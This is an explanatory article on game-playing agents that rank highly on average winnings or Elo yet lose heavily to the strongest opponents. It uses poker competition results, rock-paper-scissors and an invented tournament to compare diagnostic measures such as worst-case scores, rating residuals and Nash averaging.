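# Game-playing agents that look strong overall but collapse against the strongest opponents

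## What does it mean for a strong agent to collapse against the strongest opponents?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as poker, chess or Go. The rule it uses to choose them, often a neural network, is its policy. Researchers usually judge an agent by its results against a set of opponents, called the field, and summarize those results as one number, such as average winnings or an Elo rating, which they use to predict the chance of winning any given pairing. An agent with a high number usually holds its own against good players as well as beating bad ones, but some agents with high numbers lose heavily to the best players in the same field. An agent collapses when its results against the top of the field are far worse than its overall rating predicts.

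The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017, provided a clear example in its last year. In its heads-up no-limit event, pairs of programs played Texas Hold'em and could bet any amount up to the chips they held. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) explains that stacks were reset after every hand and that each pair played the same cards twice with the seats swapped, so that lucky cards favoured neither side. Every hand opens with two forced bets, a small blind and a big blind of twice the size, and the organisers measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 of these units per hand, halfway between the small blind (500) and the big blind (1,000).

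Thirteen programs entered the 2017 no-limit hold'em competition. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) lists Intermission first, at +330 over the whole field, and PokerBot5 second, at +327. The two were nearly level, and confidence in their order was only a little over 65%. But the competition also ranked programs by elimination, and PokerBot5 came fifth in that ranking, averaging −209 against the four programs above it.

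Where did the +327 come from, then? PokerBot5 had twelve opponents, so its twelve results add up to 12 × 327, or about 3,925. The four results against the leaders add up to 4 × −209, or about −838. That leaves some 4,763 for the other eight opponents, which is +595 each. On average PokerBot5 was taking from those eight about four fifths of what they would have lost by folding every hand. (The figure is approximate, because a couple of teams entered different versions of their programs under the two rankings.)

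The same sum works for any program in the results, and it's worth setting a few side by side.

| Program | Average, whole field | Place by elimination | Average against programs placed above it | What the whole-field average predicts there | Implied average against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feste | +305 | 2nd | −35 | −22 | +336 |
| PokerBot5 | +327 | 5th | −209 | +42 | +595 |
| Slumbot | +34 | 6th | −107 | −237 | +135 |
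| ASHE | +139 | 8th | −198 | −49 | +610 |

The predictions use a deliberately crude assumption that each program has a single strength and that the margin between two programs is the difference in their strengths. The four programs above PokerBot5 averaged +281 over the whole field, 46 less than PokerBot5's own average. Because no program plays itself, that gap must be multiplied by 12/13, which gives PokerBot5 a predicted margin of +42 against those four. Its actual result was about 250 below that prediction. ASHE fell about 150 short of its own prediction. Slumbot, whose overall average looks mediocre, did about 130 better against the programs above it than its average predicts.

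The size of the loss in the fourth column matters, but the minus sign alone proves nothing. An elimination ranking removes the program with the lowest average among those still in, and in a game where one side's winnings are the other side's losses, that average can't be above zero. Every program therefore goes out with a loss or, at best, a tie. The four programs above PokerBot5 also finished in the top five on total winnings, a measure on which PokerBot5 itself did very well, so they weren't just the ones that happened to beat it.

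### Two ways of naming a winner

PokerBot5 nearly won the total bankroll ranking, which adds up each program's winnings against all opponents and puts the program with the most chips first. The elimination ranking, called bankroll instant run-off, starts from the same results. It removes the program with the lowest average winnings, recomputes the averages among the remaining programs, and repeats until one is left.

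The *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) shows the whole procedure on a small scale. It gives the results of the four no-limit entries as a matchup table, which lists each agent's win rate or average winnings against each other agent. *Game Arena* (2026) used the same format for ten language models, which played all 45 pairings of heads-up no-limit poker. Each figure in the 2008 table is what the program on the left won per hand, in small bets, from the program at the top.

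| | Tartanian2 | BluffBot | Hyperborean | Ballarat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | | −0.611 | −0.625 | +5.371 | +1.378 |
| BluffBot | +0.611 | | −0.109 | +2.566 | +1.023 |
| Hyperborean | +0.625 | +0.109 | | +2.130 | +0.954 |
| Ballarat | −5.371 | −2.566 | −2.130 | | −3.355 |

Tartanian2, from Carnegie Mellon University, has the best average by a good margin, but its whole lead comes from its matches against Ballarat. Ballarat drops out in the first round of the run-off. Tartanian2 averages −0.618 against the other two remaining programs, so it drops out next, and Hyperborean then beats BluffBot. The run-off therefore reverses the order of the top three on total winnings. Without Ballarat in the competition, nobody would have thought Tartanian2 was the strongest program.

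In announcing the 2007 event, AAAI, the artificial-intelligence society that hosted it, named two qualities for judging the programs: robustness, meaning the ability to beat any opponent head-to-head, and the ability to learn, meaning to take more money from weaker opponents. Ranking by total bankroll rewards the ability to learn, while ranking by run-off mostly rewards robustness. *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI* (Gibson, 2012) explains that Gibson's group at the University of Alberta modified its two-player programs for total bankroll, with changes from year to year, to win more from the weaker entries.

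The two rules have produced different winners. In heads-up limit poker, where bets come in fixed sizes, the University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group (2010) listed PULPO, by Marv Andersen, as the 2010 winner on total bankroll. Rockhopper, GGValuta and Hyperborean took the top three places in the run-off, and PULPO was not among them. In the 2012 no-limit event, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, Little.Rock won on total bankroll by taking a lot of chips from the weaker entries, while Hyperborean won the run-off without losing a one-on-one match and finished second on total bankroll.

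The run-off does not necessarily give a truer ranking than total bankroll, as the 2017 eliminations show. Slumbot went out when six programs remained, with an average of −107 a hand against the other five. PokerBot5 survived that round, so its own average was no worse than −107, even though it was losing an average of 209 a hand to the four leaders. It must therefore have been winning about 300 a hand or more from Slumbot. That match accounts for so much of Slumbot's loss that Slumbot can have been losing at most about 58 a hand on average to the four leaders. Sampling error makes both of these estimates approximate. Slumbot thus did far better than PokerBot5 against the four best programs but finished lower in the run-off, because PokerBot5 was still there to win so much from it.

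### The game theory, by way of rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game that illustrates all the ideas needed for the poker case. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. A policy in this game is a set of three probabilities, one for each throw, such as "always rock" or "rock half the time, paper a quarter, scissors a quarter". In the matchup table for the three simplest policies, always-paper beats always-rock, always-scissors beats always-paper, and always-rock beats always-scissors. These results are cyclic, meaning that no single ranking explains them.

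Now take the player who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this can throw paper every time, which beats rock (half of all rounds), loses to scissors (a quarter) and draws the rest, for an average score of +0.25. Always throwing rock averages 0, and always throwing scissors averages −0.25. So always throwing paper is the best response, the policy that scores highest against this one fixed policy.

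Exploitability is measured against a baseline set by a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players throw each option a third of the time, and the average score between them, called the value of the game, is 0. The exploitability of a policy is how much a best response to it gains beyond that value. If *u*(*b*, *p*) is what policy *b* earns on average against policy *p*, and *v* is the value to the player using *b*, then the exploitability of *p* is the maximum of *u*(*b*, *p*) over all possible *b*, minus *v*. The equilibrium player has an exploitability of 0, and the rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 0.25. A policy that does best against one opponent can still be highly exploitable. Always-paper is the best response to the rock-heavy player, but it has an exploitability of 1 because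 scissors beats it every time.

The equilibrium player breaks even in the long run against every opponent, even one who always throws rock. Suppose there are ten opponents, eight who always throw scissors and two who always throw paper. Always-rock averages +0.6 against them and the equilibrium player averages 0, so always-rock is the better player if we judge by total winnings.

Poker players face the same choice in a less extreme form. *Computer poker* (Rubin and Watson, 2011) notes that a near-equilibrium strategy may not lose but will win less from weak opponents than it could, whereas a strategy that exploits an opponent's weaknesses departs from equilibrium and so becomes exploitable itself. In poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy does profit from many mistakes, but it isn't tailored to exploit them. Gibson argued that equilibrium play would be optimal for the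 run-off, since in a fair two-player game no opponent can do better than tie against it in the long run. He added that Texas Hold'em was too large at the time for an exact equilibrium to be computed, so the teams computed approximate ones on simplified versions of the game.

"Collapse" describes which opponents an agent's results come from, and whether it is a fault depends on which opponents the agent will meet next. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) takes the goal to be the largest total reward against the opponents an agent actually meets, and criticizes equilibrium play for ignoring what the agent can observe about them. By that standard, PokerBot5 had an excellent tournament. *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems* (Bard, 2016) treats performance against suboptimal agents and robustness against worst-case agents as separate objectives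 that a designer can trade off, which seems the right approach.

A collapse against one opponent puts a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, which is how much it would lose to the worst possible opponent. The competition's programs alternated seats, so the value of the game was zero. If an opponent reliably wins 209 a hand from a fixed policy, a best response would win at least as much, so the policy's exploitability is at least 209. (The argument needs more care if PokerBot5 changed its play during a match.) But you can't tell from exploitability which of two imperfect programs will beat the other. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) probed several of the competition's programs for weaknesses and found Act1 the least exploitable of those tested, though Slumbot had beaten it one-on-one in the competition.

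Each of the three simplest policies in rock-paper-scissors beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the game has no generally strong opponents for an agent to collapse against. Poker does have such opponents, such as Intermission and Feste, which won money from the field as a whole and also held up against the top players. But a game with real differences in skill can also have cycles, so interpreting a given defeat takes some work.

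### Four kinds of defeat

Sometimes an agent is just a bit weaker than the best. In 2017, Feste lost 35 per hand to Intermission, compared with the loss of 22 expected from its overall average. GS4-Beta, one of nine programs in the 2008 limit event, is a more instructive example. It won the bankroll ranking at +0.201 small bets per hand but came only fifth by number of opponents beaten, because it lost to all four of the programs just behind it in the bankroll ranking. This pattern resembles PokerBot5's, but GS4-Beta's four losses were close matches that all happened to go the same way. It lost between 0.02 and 0.036 small bets per hand in each, while winning about 0.7 from each of the two weakest entries.

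A fall in rank is therefore poor evidence of a collapse unless we also know the margins. The published list of winners for 2010 gives only places, so we can't tell from it whether PULPO lost to the leaders narrowly or heavily.

Two other programs from that 2008 limit event show what a collapse against generally strong opponents looks like. GGValuta and PokeMinnLimit2 had similar averages over the field, +0.159 and +0.145, so they rank next to each other by average. Against the top four, GGValuta came out about even, with results between −0.005 and +0.036. PokeMinnLimit2 lost to the same four by between 0.153 and 0.202 and also lost to GGValuta, but made up the difference with +0.743 and +1.265 against the bottom two. This is a collapse because the losses are large relative to the agent's average, they recur against several strong opponents, and those opponents do well against nearly everybody.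 The evidence is stronger when different teams built the opponents, as four teams did here, because five copies of one program count as only one piece of evidence.

The first competition, in 2006, included a different sort of defeat. Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* reports the results of its four-program bankroll tournament, in which Hyperborean beat everyone. Among the other three, BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 0.53 small bets per hand, Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1.17, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 0.19. BluffBot finished second overall and Teddy last, yet BluffBot lost more per hand to Teddy than to Hyperborean. Its loss to Teddy was more than six standard deviations from zero, which luck won't explain, so something in Teddy's play must have countered something in BluffBot's.

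BluffBot did not collapse against the strongest opponent, since it lost to Hyperborean by only 0.05. The opponent's row of the matchup table can show whether an agent lost to a counter-strategy. If that opponent loses to programs that the agent beats, the results form a loop. Another test is to remove the opponent and recompute the results. BluffBot's trouble would disappear without Teddy, whereas PokeMinnLimit2 loses to five strong programs, so removing any one of them would still leave four losses.

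A strong agent can also lose to an exploiter, an agent trained only to beat one particular agent or group of agents. An exploiter can be very weak against everyone else. The always-paper player above is a simple example, and superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents that otherwise play Go poorly. Poker researchers encountered this weakness in exploiters early on. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2008) set out to build counter-strategies that still exploit a suspected tendency but are substantially more robust than plain best responses.

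A loss to an exploiter can look the same on a matchup table as BluffBot's loss to Teddy, but the two opponents are developed differently. Teddy's author entered it against the whole field, and nothing in the 2006 report suggests that he had BluffBot in mind. An exploiter's developer trains it against the target or studies the target's play, and can keep trying until something works. Identifying an exploiter therefore requires its training history and its results against agents it has never met. Usually the exploiter won't be in the table, because no one has built it yet. A spotless matchup table rules out a collapse within that field, but it is very weak evidence of how the agent would do against an opponent built to beat it.

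The categories can overlap. An agent may collapse against the leaders and also be vulnerable to an exploiter. An exploiter might also prove to be a strong player in general when tested more widely. Its victim has then lost to a strong opponent, and the exploiter's origin matters less.

All of these comparisons need enough independent games. In February 2016 Carnegie Mellon University announced that Baby Tartanian8, its entry in that year's no-limit event, had come first on total bankroll and third in the run-off. It looked like a mild case of a program that does better against the field than against the field's best members. In August Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, retracted the run-off order. The organisers had run extra matches to separate the top four programs, but a mix-up over the random seeds meant that all of those matches used the same sequence of cards, so the effective sample size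 between the top programs was two. They played new matches with properly shuffled cards, and Baby Tartanian8 came first. Spice and Froelich, in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*, then reported that it had won under both rules.

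## Why do average scores and Elo ratings hide the problem?

An average score counts points the same whichever opponents they came from, which is how PokerBot5 came second in 2017 despite its losses to the leaders. Elo ratings don't fix this in a tournament where everybody plays everybody equally often, because they put the players in the same order as their average scores. This is true even though a player gains more rating points for beating a highly rated opponent than for beating a low-rated one.

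### The Elo formula and what it assumes

Arpad Elo devised his system for chess. Each player has one rating, and if A's rating is *r* and B's is *q*, the predicted chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*q* − *r*)/400)).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings. It is 50% for equal ratings, 76% for a player who leads by 200 points, and 91% for one who leads by 400. After each game the organiser adds *K* × (result − prediction) to a player's rating, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is a constant such as 16 or 32. With *K* at 32, a favourite who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss.

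Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, derives this formula from the older Bradley-Terry model. That model gives each player a positive strength, and a player of strength *a* beats a player of strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). If we write the strengths as 10^(*r*/400) and 10^(*q*/400), we get the Elo formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry unknowingly repeated in 1952.

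The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one strength per player is enough to predict every pairing, which implies that odds multiply along any chain of players (equivalently, log-odds add). If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1955 argument by Good for the converse, that Bradley-Terry is the only model in which odds multiply along chains. Anyone who uses Elo to predict results therefore also assumes that odds multiply this way.

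The rules of most games don't guarantee that the chain rule holds. Lin gives the example of a player rated 1500 who consistently loses to a player rated 1300 because of how their styles match up, even though the Elo formula gives the higher-rated player a 76% chance of winning.

### An agent that tops the table and loses to the best

A hypothetical tournament shows what happens when the chain rule fails. Agent X is very good at punishing weak play but helpless against good play. Its opponents are two strong agents and either five or six weak ones, and every pair of agents plays the same number of games.

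| | Against X | Against each strong agent | Against each weak agent | Average with five weak agents | Average with six weak agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 10% | 98% | 72.9% | 76.0% |
| Each strong agent | 90% | 50% | 75% | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| Each weak agent | 2% | 25% | 50% | 36.0% | 37.8% |

When the field includes six weak agents, X has the highest average score, even though it loses nine out of ten games to each of the two agents ranked just below it.

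On a balanced schedule, Elo ratings fitted to the same results rank the players in the order of their won-lost records. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result. It follows from a proof by Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, that each player's predicted total of wins under the fitted ratings equals the player's actual total. If A has a higher rating than B, the formula gives A a better chance than B against any other opponent, and a better than even chance against B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, so A has actually won more games.

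X therefore also has the highest Elo rating. The best-fitting ratings put it 285 points above the weak agents and 20 points above the strong ones, but they predict individual matchups poorly.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X against a strong agent | 10% | 53% |
| X against a weak agent | 98% | 84% |
| A strong agent against a weak agent | 75% | 82% |

The errors cancel in the totals, so X should win 6.08 games out of eight, one against each opponent, whichever column we use. The same happens in the rating updates. With *K* at 32, X loses an average of 13.7 points per game against a strong agent and gains 4.6 per game against a weak one. It plays six weak agents for every two strong ones, so the gains and losses balance and its rating stays the same.

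More games wouldn't help, because the ratings depend only on each player's total score. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, every player has one win. Reversing all three results still leaves every player with one win, so the fitted ratings don't change. Many different matchup tables therefore produce the same Elo ratings, and X's table produces the same ratings as one in which X actually wins 53% of its games against the strong agents.

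The equal schedule matters. On the many online ladders that pair players of similar rating, X would meet the strong agents more often than the weak ones. It would lose points faster than it could win them back, so its rating would fall. Elo's extra credit for beating good players changes the ranking only when players face different opponents.

### A collapse without a cycle

The usual example of Elo's failure is rock-paper-scissors, where the three pure strategies get equal ratings and the formula predicts a 50% win rate between any two, though one always beats the other. Balduzzi and colleagues found a milder version of this among Go programs. They fitted Elo ratings to seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a program called Zen. One AlphaGo variant used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which proposes moves. The value-network variant beat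 the policy-network variant in 70% of games, the policy-network variant beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value-network variant in 60% of games. The Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

But X's results contain no such cycle. The strong agents beat both X and the weak agents, and X beats the weak agents. Ranking the strong agents first, X second and the weak agents last gives the correct favourite in every pairing, yet Elo doesn't produce that ranking. Checking a table for cycles therefore won't rule out a collapse.

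X's results break the chain rule. X is a 49-to-1 favourite over a weak agent, and a strong agent is only a 3-to-1 favourite over the same weak agent, so the rule predicts that X is a 49-to-3 favourite over the strong agent and wins 94% of their games. In fact X wins 10%. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if the log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A add up to zero for every three players. They call the part that Elo ratings can't reproduce the "cyclic component" of the table. The name can mislead, because X's table has a large cyclic component but no cycle of victories.

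*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) distinguishes transitivity from the stronger condition that Elo needs. A game is transitive if A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. Elo also requires the log-odds of A beating C to equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. In the paper's three-player counterexample, player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. If those win rates are 55% and 90%, player 1 averages 55% and player 2 averages 67.5%, so Elo ranks player 2 first even though player 1 beats both opponents more often than not.

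That is an error in the ranking, but it is hardly a collapse, since player 2 loses to player 1 only narrowly. With three players arranged like this, player 2 can't come first if it loses more than two games in three to player 1, because it has only one weak opponent to make up the difference. X can lose nine games in ten to the stronger player and still come first because it has six weak opponents.

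### How copies of a weak opponent change the winner

Adding a sixth weak agent changes who wins the tournament, even though it is a near-copy of the other five and its results add nothing to what we know about X and the strong agents. X averages 0.98 wins against each weak agent and a strong agent averages 0.75, so each extra copy gives X another 0.23 wins relative to a strong agent. X is 0.05 wins behind with five weak agents and 0.18 ahead with six. Its Elo rating goes from about 6 points below a strong agent's to 20 points above. With fifty weak agents, X would average 94.6% and a strong agent 74.8%, even though X would still win only 10% of its games against the strong agents.

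If a third strong agent joins the field with six weak ones, X drops behind again. An organiser could get either result by choosing which agents to invite, without changing how any of them plays.

Adding copies of one agent to the pool can change the other agents' average scores and Elo ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi and colleagues) lists this as one of the two main problems with Elo, along with the assumption that skill is transitive. In its example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have equal averages. When a second copy of C joins, B has two opponents it nearly always beats and A has two it nearly always loses to. B's average win rate rises to 66% and A's falls to 34%, which falsely suggests that B is the best agent. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of agents trained to play football in teams, likewise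 warns that adding scissors players to a rock-paper-scissors tournament gives the rock player a high Elo rating.

Adding copies of an agent can also make Elo's predictions less accurate without changing the ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents and no cycle: A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With one B in the field, the best-fitting Elo ratings give A a 78% chance against C, which is already too low. Lanctot and colleagues report that the prediction drops to 63% with ten copies of B, because the near-even matchups with B then far outweigh A's lopsided record against C.

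Near-copies are common because developers save a program at many points during training and enter several versions, or test a new version against earlier ones. Seven of the eight Go programs in the example above came from one family. The danger is greater when developers also use ratings to guide training. Balduzzi and colleagues mention population-based training, in which a program repeatedly replaces the worst agents in a group with altered copies of the best. This process would copy an agent that is rated highly only because the group contains many opponents it beats easily.

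A large field can hide a loss to a specialist just as easily. Suppose a champion wins 80% of its games against each of 99 ordinary opponents, and then an exploiter joins that beats the champion every time and loses to everyone else. The champion's average falls from 80% to 79.2%. Nobody reading the ranking would notice, and the exploiter would rank last. The average hides both this loss and X's losses to strong players because each opponent's weight in it depends on how many others there are.

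### A different yardstick, a different order

The comparisons so far have tested agents against each other. Testing them against an outside program may reverse their ranking. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) found this in *BRExIt* while preparing test opponents for Connect4. They trained one agent by self-play, choosing its opponent for each game at random from earlier copies of itself, and saved it after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games. Then they played 1,000 games between each pair of saved versions. The later versions consistently beat the earlier ones, so any average or Elo rating within the group would have put the 200,000-game version last.

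A later version might have learned to exploit weaknesses in its predecessors that unrelated opponents don't share, so the researchers also tested all three against Monte Carlo tree search, a method that picks a move by sampling many possible continuations of the game. Tree search plays better with more samples, or iterations, so they measured each version's strength by how many iterations tree search needed to win 80% of its games. Tree search needed 95 iterations against the 200,000-game version and 79 against each of the two later versions. The 200,000-game version was the weakest in direct matches but the strongest on this measure, so Hernandez and colleagues called it "strong" in the main paper, called the 600,000-game version "weak", and dropped the third.

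Their untested hypothesis is that the 200,000-game version plays very randomly, which disrupts the shallow plans of a search with few iterations. If that's right, its advantage might well disappear against a deeper search, and it would be difficult for one type of opponent rather than good at Connect4. A gap of 16 iterations among three versions from one training run is also weak evidence about Connect4 agents in general. It does show that how strong these agents appeared depended on the opponent. Tree search was the sensible choice of opponent for this project, since the agents used it themselves during training.

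### When the average is the right number

Averages and Elo ratings are still useful because they need relatively few games. Nine agents have 36 pairings, but a thousand have 499,500, and few organisers have the resources to play all of those often enough to learn much about each one. Elo ratings also give a prediction for two players who have never met.

Average scores are also more stable than the results of single pairings. If every pair in X's tournament plays 100 games, the standard error on a single pairing can reach 5 percentage points, while the error on an average over eight opponents is under 2. A ranking based on a few pairings among the top agents would depend more on luck, as the poker organisers found in 2016.

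Elo often predicts well even where its assumptions are false. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo's predictions were good on real games, even though the results don't follow the Bradley-Terry model and their statistics change over time. The study explains this in terms of regret, which is the difference between a method's accumulated error and the error of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Low regret is reassuring about predictions over a long run of games, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy for each pairing. The ratings in X's tournament are already the best fixed ratings for that field, yet their predictions for X's games against the strong agents are off by 43 percentage points.

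*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared how quickly different methods reach a correct ranking as results come in. On artificial data, with eight agents and fifty tasks, plain averaging was among the fastest methods and Elo was close behind. On scores from eight agents playing 57 Atari video games, plain averaging came last of sixteen methods, with an average error of 0.242 in ranking the top three, against 0.033 for Elo. The paper suggests caution about adding up scores across different tasks, a step Elo avoids by counting only which agent scored higher. Nash averaging, the replacement that Balduzzi and colleagues had proposed, also did poorly, at 0.241. These results are good evidence that Elo dependably recovers a consensus ranking, but weak evidence about collapse, because the agents never played each other and the study assumed that one ranking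 was correct. For the Atari data, the correct ranking was taken to be the one that disagreed least with the 57 games as a whole.

The best argument for using an agent's average win rate is that it equals the agent's chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the field. If future opponents will come in the same proportions, the agent with the highest average is the one to choose, even if it collapses against the strongest opponents. Suppose you could enter either X or one of the strong agents in a new competition against strong and weak agents like these. X would win more games as long as more than about 63% of the opponents were weak. That makes X a safe choice on a public server full of beginners but a bad one in a knockout, where the weak agents are eliminated early and X has to play the strong ones to win.

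## How is the collapse diagnosed from matchup data?

An average doesn't show which opponents an agent beat, but the matchup table does. We can test ways of recovering this information on the invented tournament with six weak agents, where we already know that agent X has the highest average but loses nine games in ten to the two strong agents. The table below scores X and its opponents in five ways.

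| Measure | X | Each strong agent | Each weak agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the field | 76.0% | 73.8% | 37.8% |
| Average against the top three, leaving out itself | 10% | 70% | 17% |
| Worst-case score | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Nash average, as a win rate | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Place in the run-off | 3rd | joint 1st | joint 4th |

Every measure except the average puts the strong agents first. They disagree about whether X is better or worse than the weak agents.

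### Results against the top of the field

The simplest check, which exposed PokerBot5, is to average an agent's results against the opponents ranked above it. This doesn't work for X, because X is ranked first. A safer check picks a top group, here the three agents with the highest averages, and scores every agent against everyone in that group except itself. X averages 10% and each strong agent averages 70%. Even the weak agents do better than X, at 17%, although their scores include games against X, which they nearly always lose.

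A low score shows a collapse only if it is below the score predicted for that agent. The best-fitting Elo ratings predict that a weak agent will average 17% against the top three, and it does. X scores 43 points below its predicted result against the strong agents.

The size of the top group is a matter of judgement. Adding one weak agent to it raises X's average from 10% to 39%, so it's worth trying several sizes. Near-copies of an agent also distort the result. If X's developers enter three versions of it, all three join the strong agents in the top five, and each version averages 30% against the other four because it wins half its games against the other two versions. Counting only one version of each program avoids this.

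### The worst-case score

An agent's worst-case score is its lowest win rate against any opponent in a stated set. X's worst-case score is 10%, while each strong agent's is 50%, its win rate against the other strong agent.

Apart from sampling error, extra copies of an opponent don't change the worst-case score, so having many weak or ordinary opponents can't hide a bad result. The champion that always lost to one exploiter averaged 79.2%, but its worst-case score is 0%.

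A worst-case score doesn't show what kind of failure produced it. X's 10% comes from games against the two best agents in the field, while the champion's 0% comes from a game against the worst. Anyone reporting a worst-case score should therefore name the opponent and give that opponent's results against everyone else. A low score can also be unremarkable. The weak agents score 2%, lower than X, but weak agents might be expected to lose about that heavily to a higher-rated agent.

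### Comparing results with ratings

The residual for each pairing is the actual result minus the result predicted from the two agents' ratings. One simple way to rate an agent is to take its mean log-odds over all nine agents, counting 0 for its result against itself. The log-odds of a win rate *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 for a 50% win rate, about 2.20 for 90% and about −2.20 for 10%. X's rating is then 2.11, a strong agent's is 0.98 and a weak agent's is −0.68. The predicted log-odds of one agent beating another are the first agent's rating minus the second's.

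| Pairing | Actual win rate | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against a strong agent | 10% | 76% | −66 points |
| X against a weak agent | 98% | 94% | +4 points |
| A strong agent against a weak agent | 75% | 84% | −9 points |

X leads a strong agent by 1.13 in these ratings, which predicts a 76% win rate in a pairing where X wins 10%. The fitted Elo ratings predicted 53%. The predictions differ because log-odds exaggerate lopsided results. Raising X's win rate against weak agents from 98% to 99% adds only one win in a hundred games but raises the log-odds from 3.89 to 4.60. A perfect record has infinite log-odds, so a common fix is to add half a win and half a loss to every pairing before taking the logarithm. The fitted Elo ratings are safer when the data are noisy. Under both methods, X wins far less often than predicted.

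The pattern of residuals helps distinguish the two failures. An agent that collapses against generally strong opponents has large negative residuals against them and small positive ones against weaker opponents, as X does. An agent that loses to a specialist has one large negative residual, against an opponent with a poor record elsewhere.

### Loops that ratings can't explain

Adding the log-odds around a loop of three players measures how far their results depart from the chain rule. The log-odds are 3.89 for X beating a weak agent, −1.10 for the weak agent beating a strong one, and 2.20 for the strong agent beating X. The sum is 4.99, whereas any set of ratings would give zero.

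Balduzzi and colleagues use a result called the Hodge decomposition to do this for a whole table at once. It splits the log-odds into a rating part and a cyclic part. Write *a*(*i*, *j*) for the log-odds of *i* beating *j* in a field of *n* agents, and *r*(*i*) for the mean log-odds of *i*. Then

*a*(*i*, *j*) = *r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*) + *c*(*i*, *j*),

where the cyclic part *c*(*i*, *j*) is the average, over every agent *k* in the field, of the loop sum *a*(*i*, *j*) + *a*(*j*, *k*) + *a*(*k*, *i*).

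So each residual, measured in log-odds, is an average of loop sums. For X against a strong agent, the loop sum is −4.99 when *k* is one of the six weak agents (the same loop as before, in the other direction) and zero when *k* is one of the other three. The average over all nine is −3.33. Adding the rating difference of 1.13 gives −2.20, the log-odds of the actual 10% result.

The squares of the two parts also add up to the total squared log-odds, so the cyclic part's share measures how much of a table the ratings miss. In this table that share is 29%, and two thirds of it comes from X's two pairings with the strong agents. The overall percentage can signal a problem, but finding the agent responsible requires the breakdown by pairing.

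Balduzzi and colleagues also propose multidimensional Elo, which gives each player some extra numbers to represent the cyclic part. In the simplest version a player has a rating *r* and two further numbers, *a* and *b*. The predicted log-odds of player 1 beating player 2 are

*r*₁ − *r*₂ + *a*₁*b*₂ − *b*₁*a*₂.

The added term changes sign when the players swap places, as log-odds must, but it doesn't have to sum to zero around a loop. For the invented tournament, one choice of (*a*, *b*) that works is (1, 0) for X, (−0.5, −3.33) for each strong agent and (0, 1.11) for each weak agent. For X against a strong agent, the added term is 1 × (−3.33) − 0 × (−0.5), or −3.33, and the prediction is 10%. Two extra numbers per player are enough to reproduce this table exactly because it contains only three kinds of agent, and a more varied table may need more.

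Ordinary Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings of Go programs. The simplest version of multidimensional Elo predicted all three favourites correctly, with win rates of 72%, 98% and 55% against actual rates of 70%, 100% and 60%. That is a good fit, but the model was tested on the same results it was fitted to, and its extra numbers can fit noise as easily as real counters. Giving each player three numbers also leaves no obvious way to rank them.

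### Why Nash averaging and the run-off disagree

Nash averaging ranks agents by their Nash average, which is their expected log-odds against a particular mixture of agents. To find that mixture, Balduzzi and colleagues imagine a game in which two people each choose an agent, or a random mixture of agents, and the payoff is the log-odds of one choice beating the other. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, each person chooses a mixture that no agent beats on average. If there are several such mixtures, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

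In the invented tournament, each strong agent is favoured to beat X and every weak agent, so the strong agents share all the weight equally. The Nash averages are 0 for a strong agent, −1.10 for a weak agent and −2.20 for X, which correspond to win rates of 50%, 25% and 10% against the strong agents. X ranks last, below six weak agents that it beats 98% of the time.

The instant run-off ranks X third. It eliminates the weak agents first, because even the last one left averages 17%, below X's 39%. X then faces only the two strong agents, averages 10% and is eliminated.

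Nash averaging and the run-off disagree because they treat X's games against weak agents differently. Nash averaging gives those games no weight, since weak agents have no share in the equilibrium mixture. That leaves only the fact that strong agents beat X more often than they beat weak agents. The run-off counts a weak agent's losses to X against the weak agent until one of them is eliminated.

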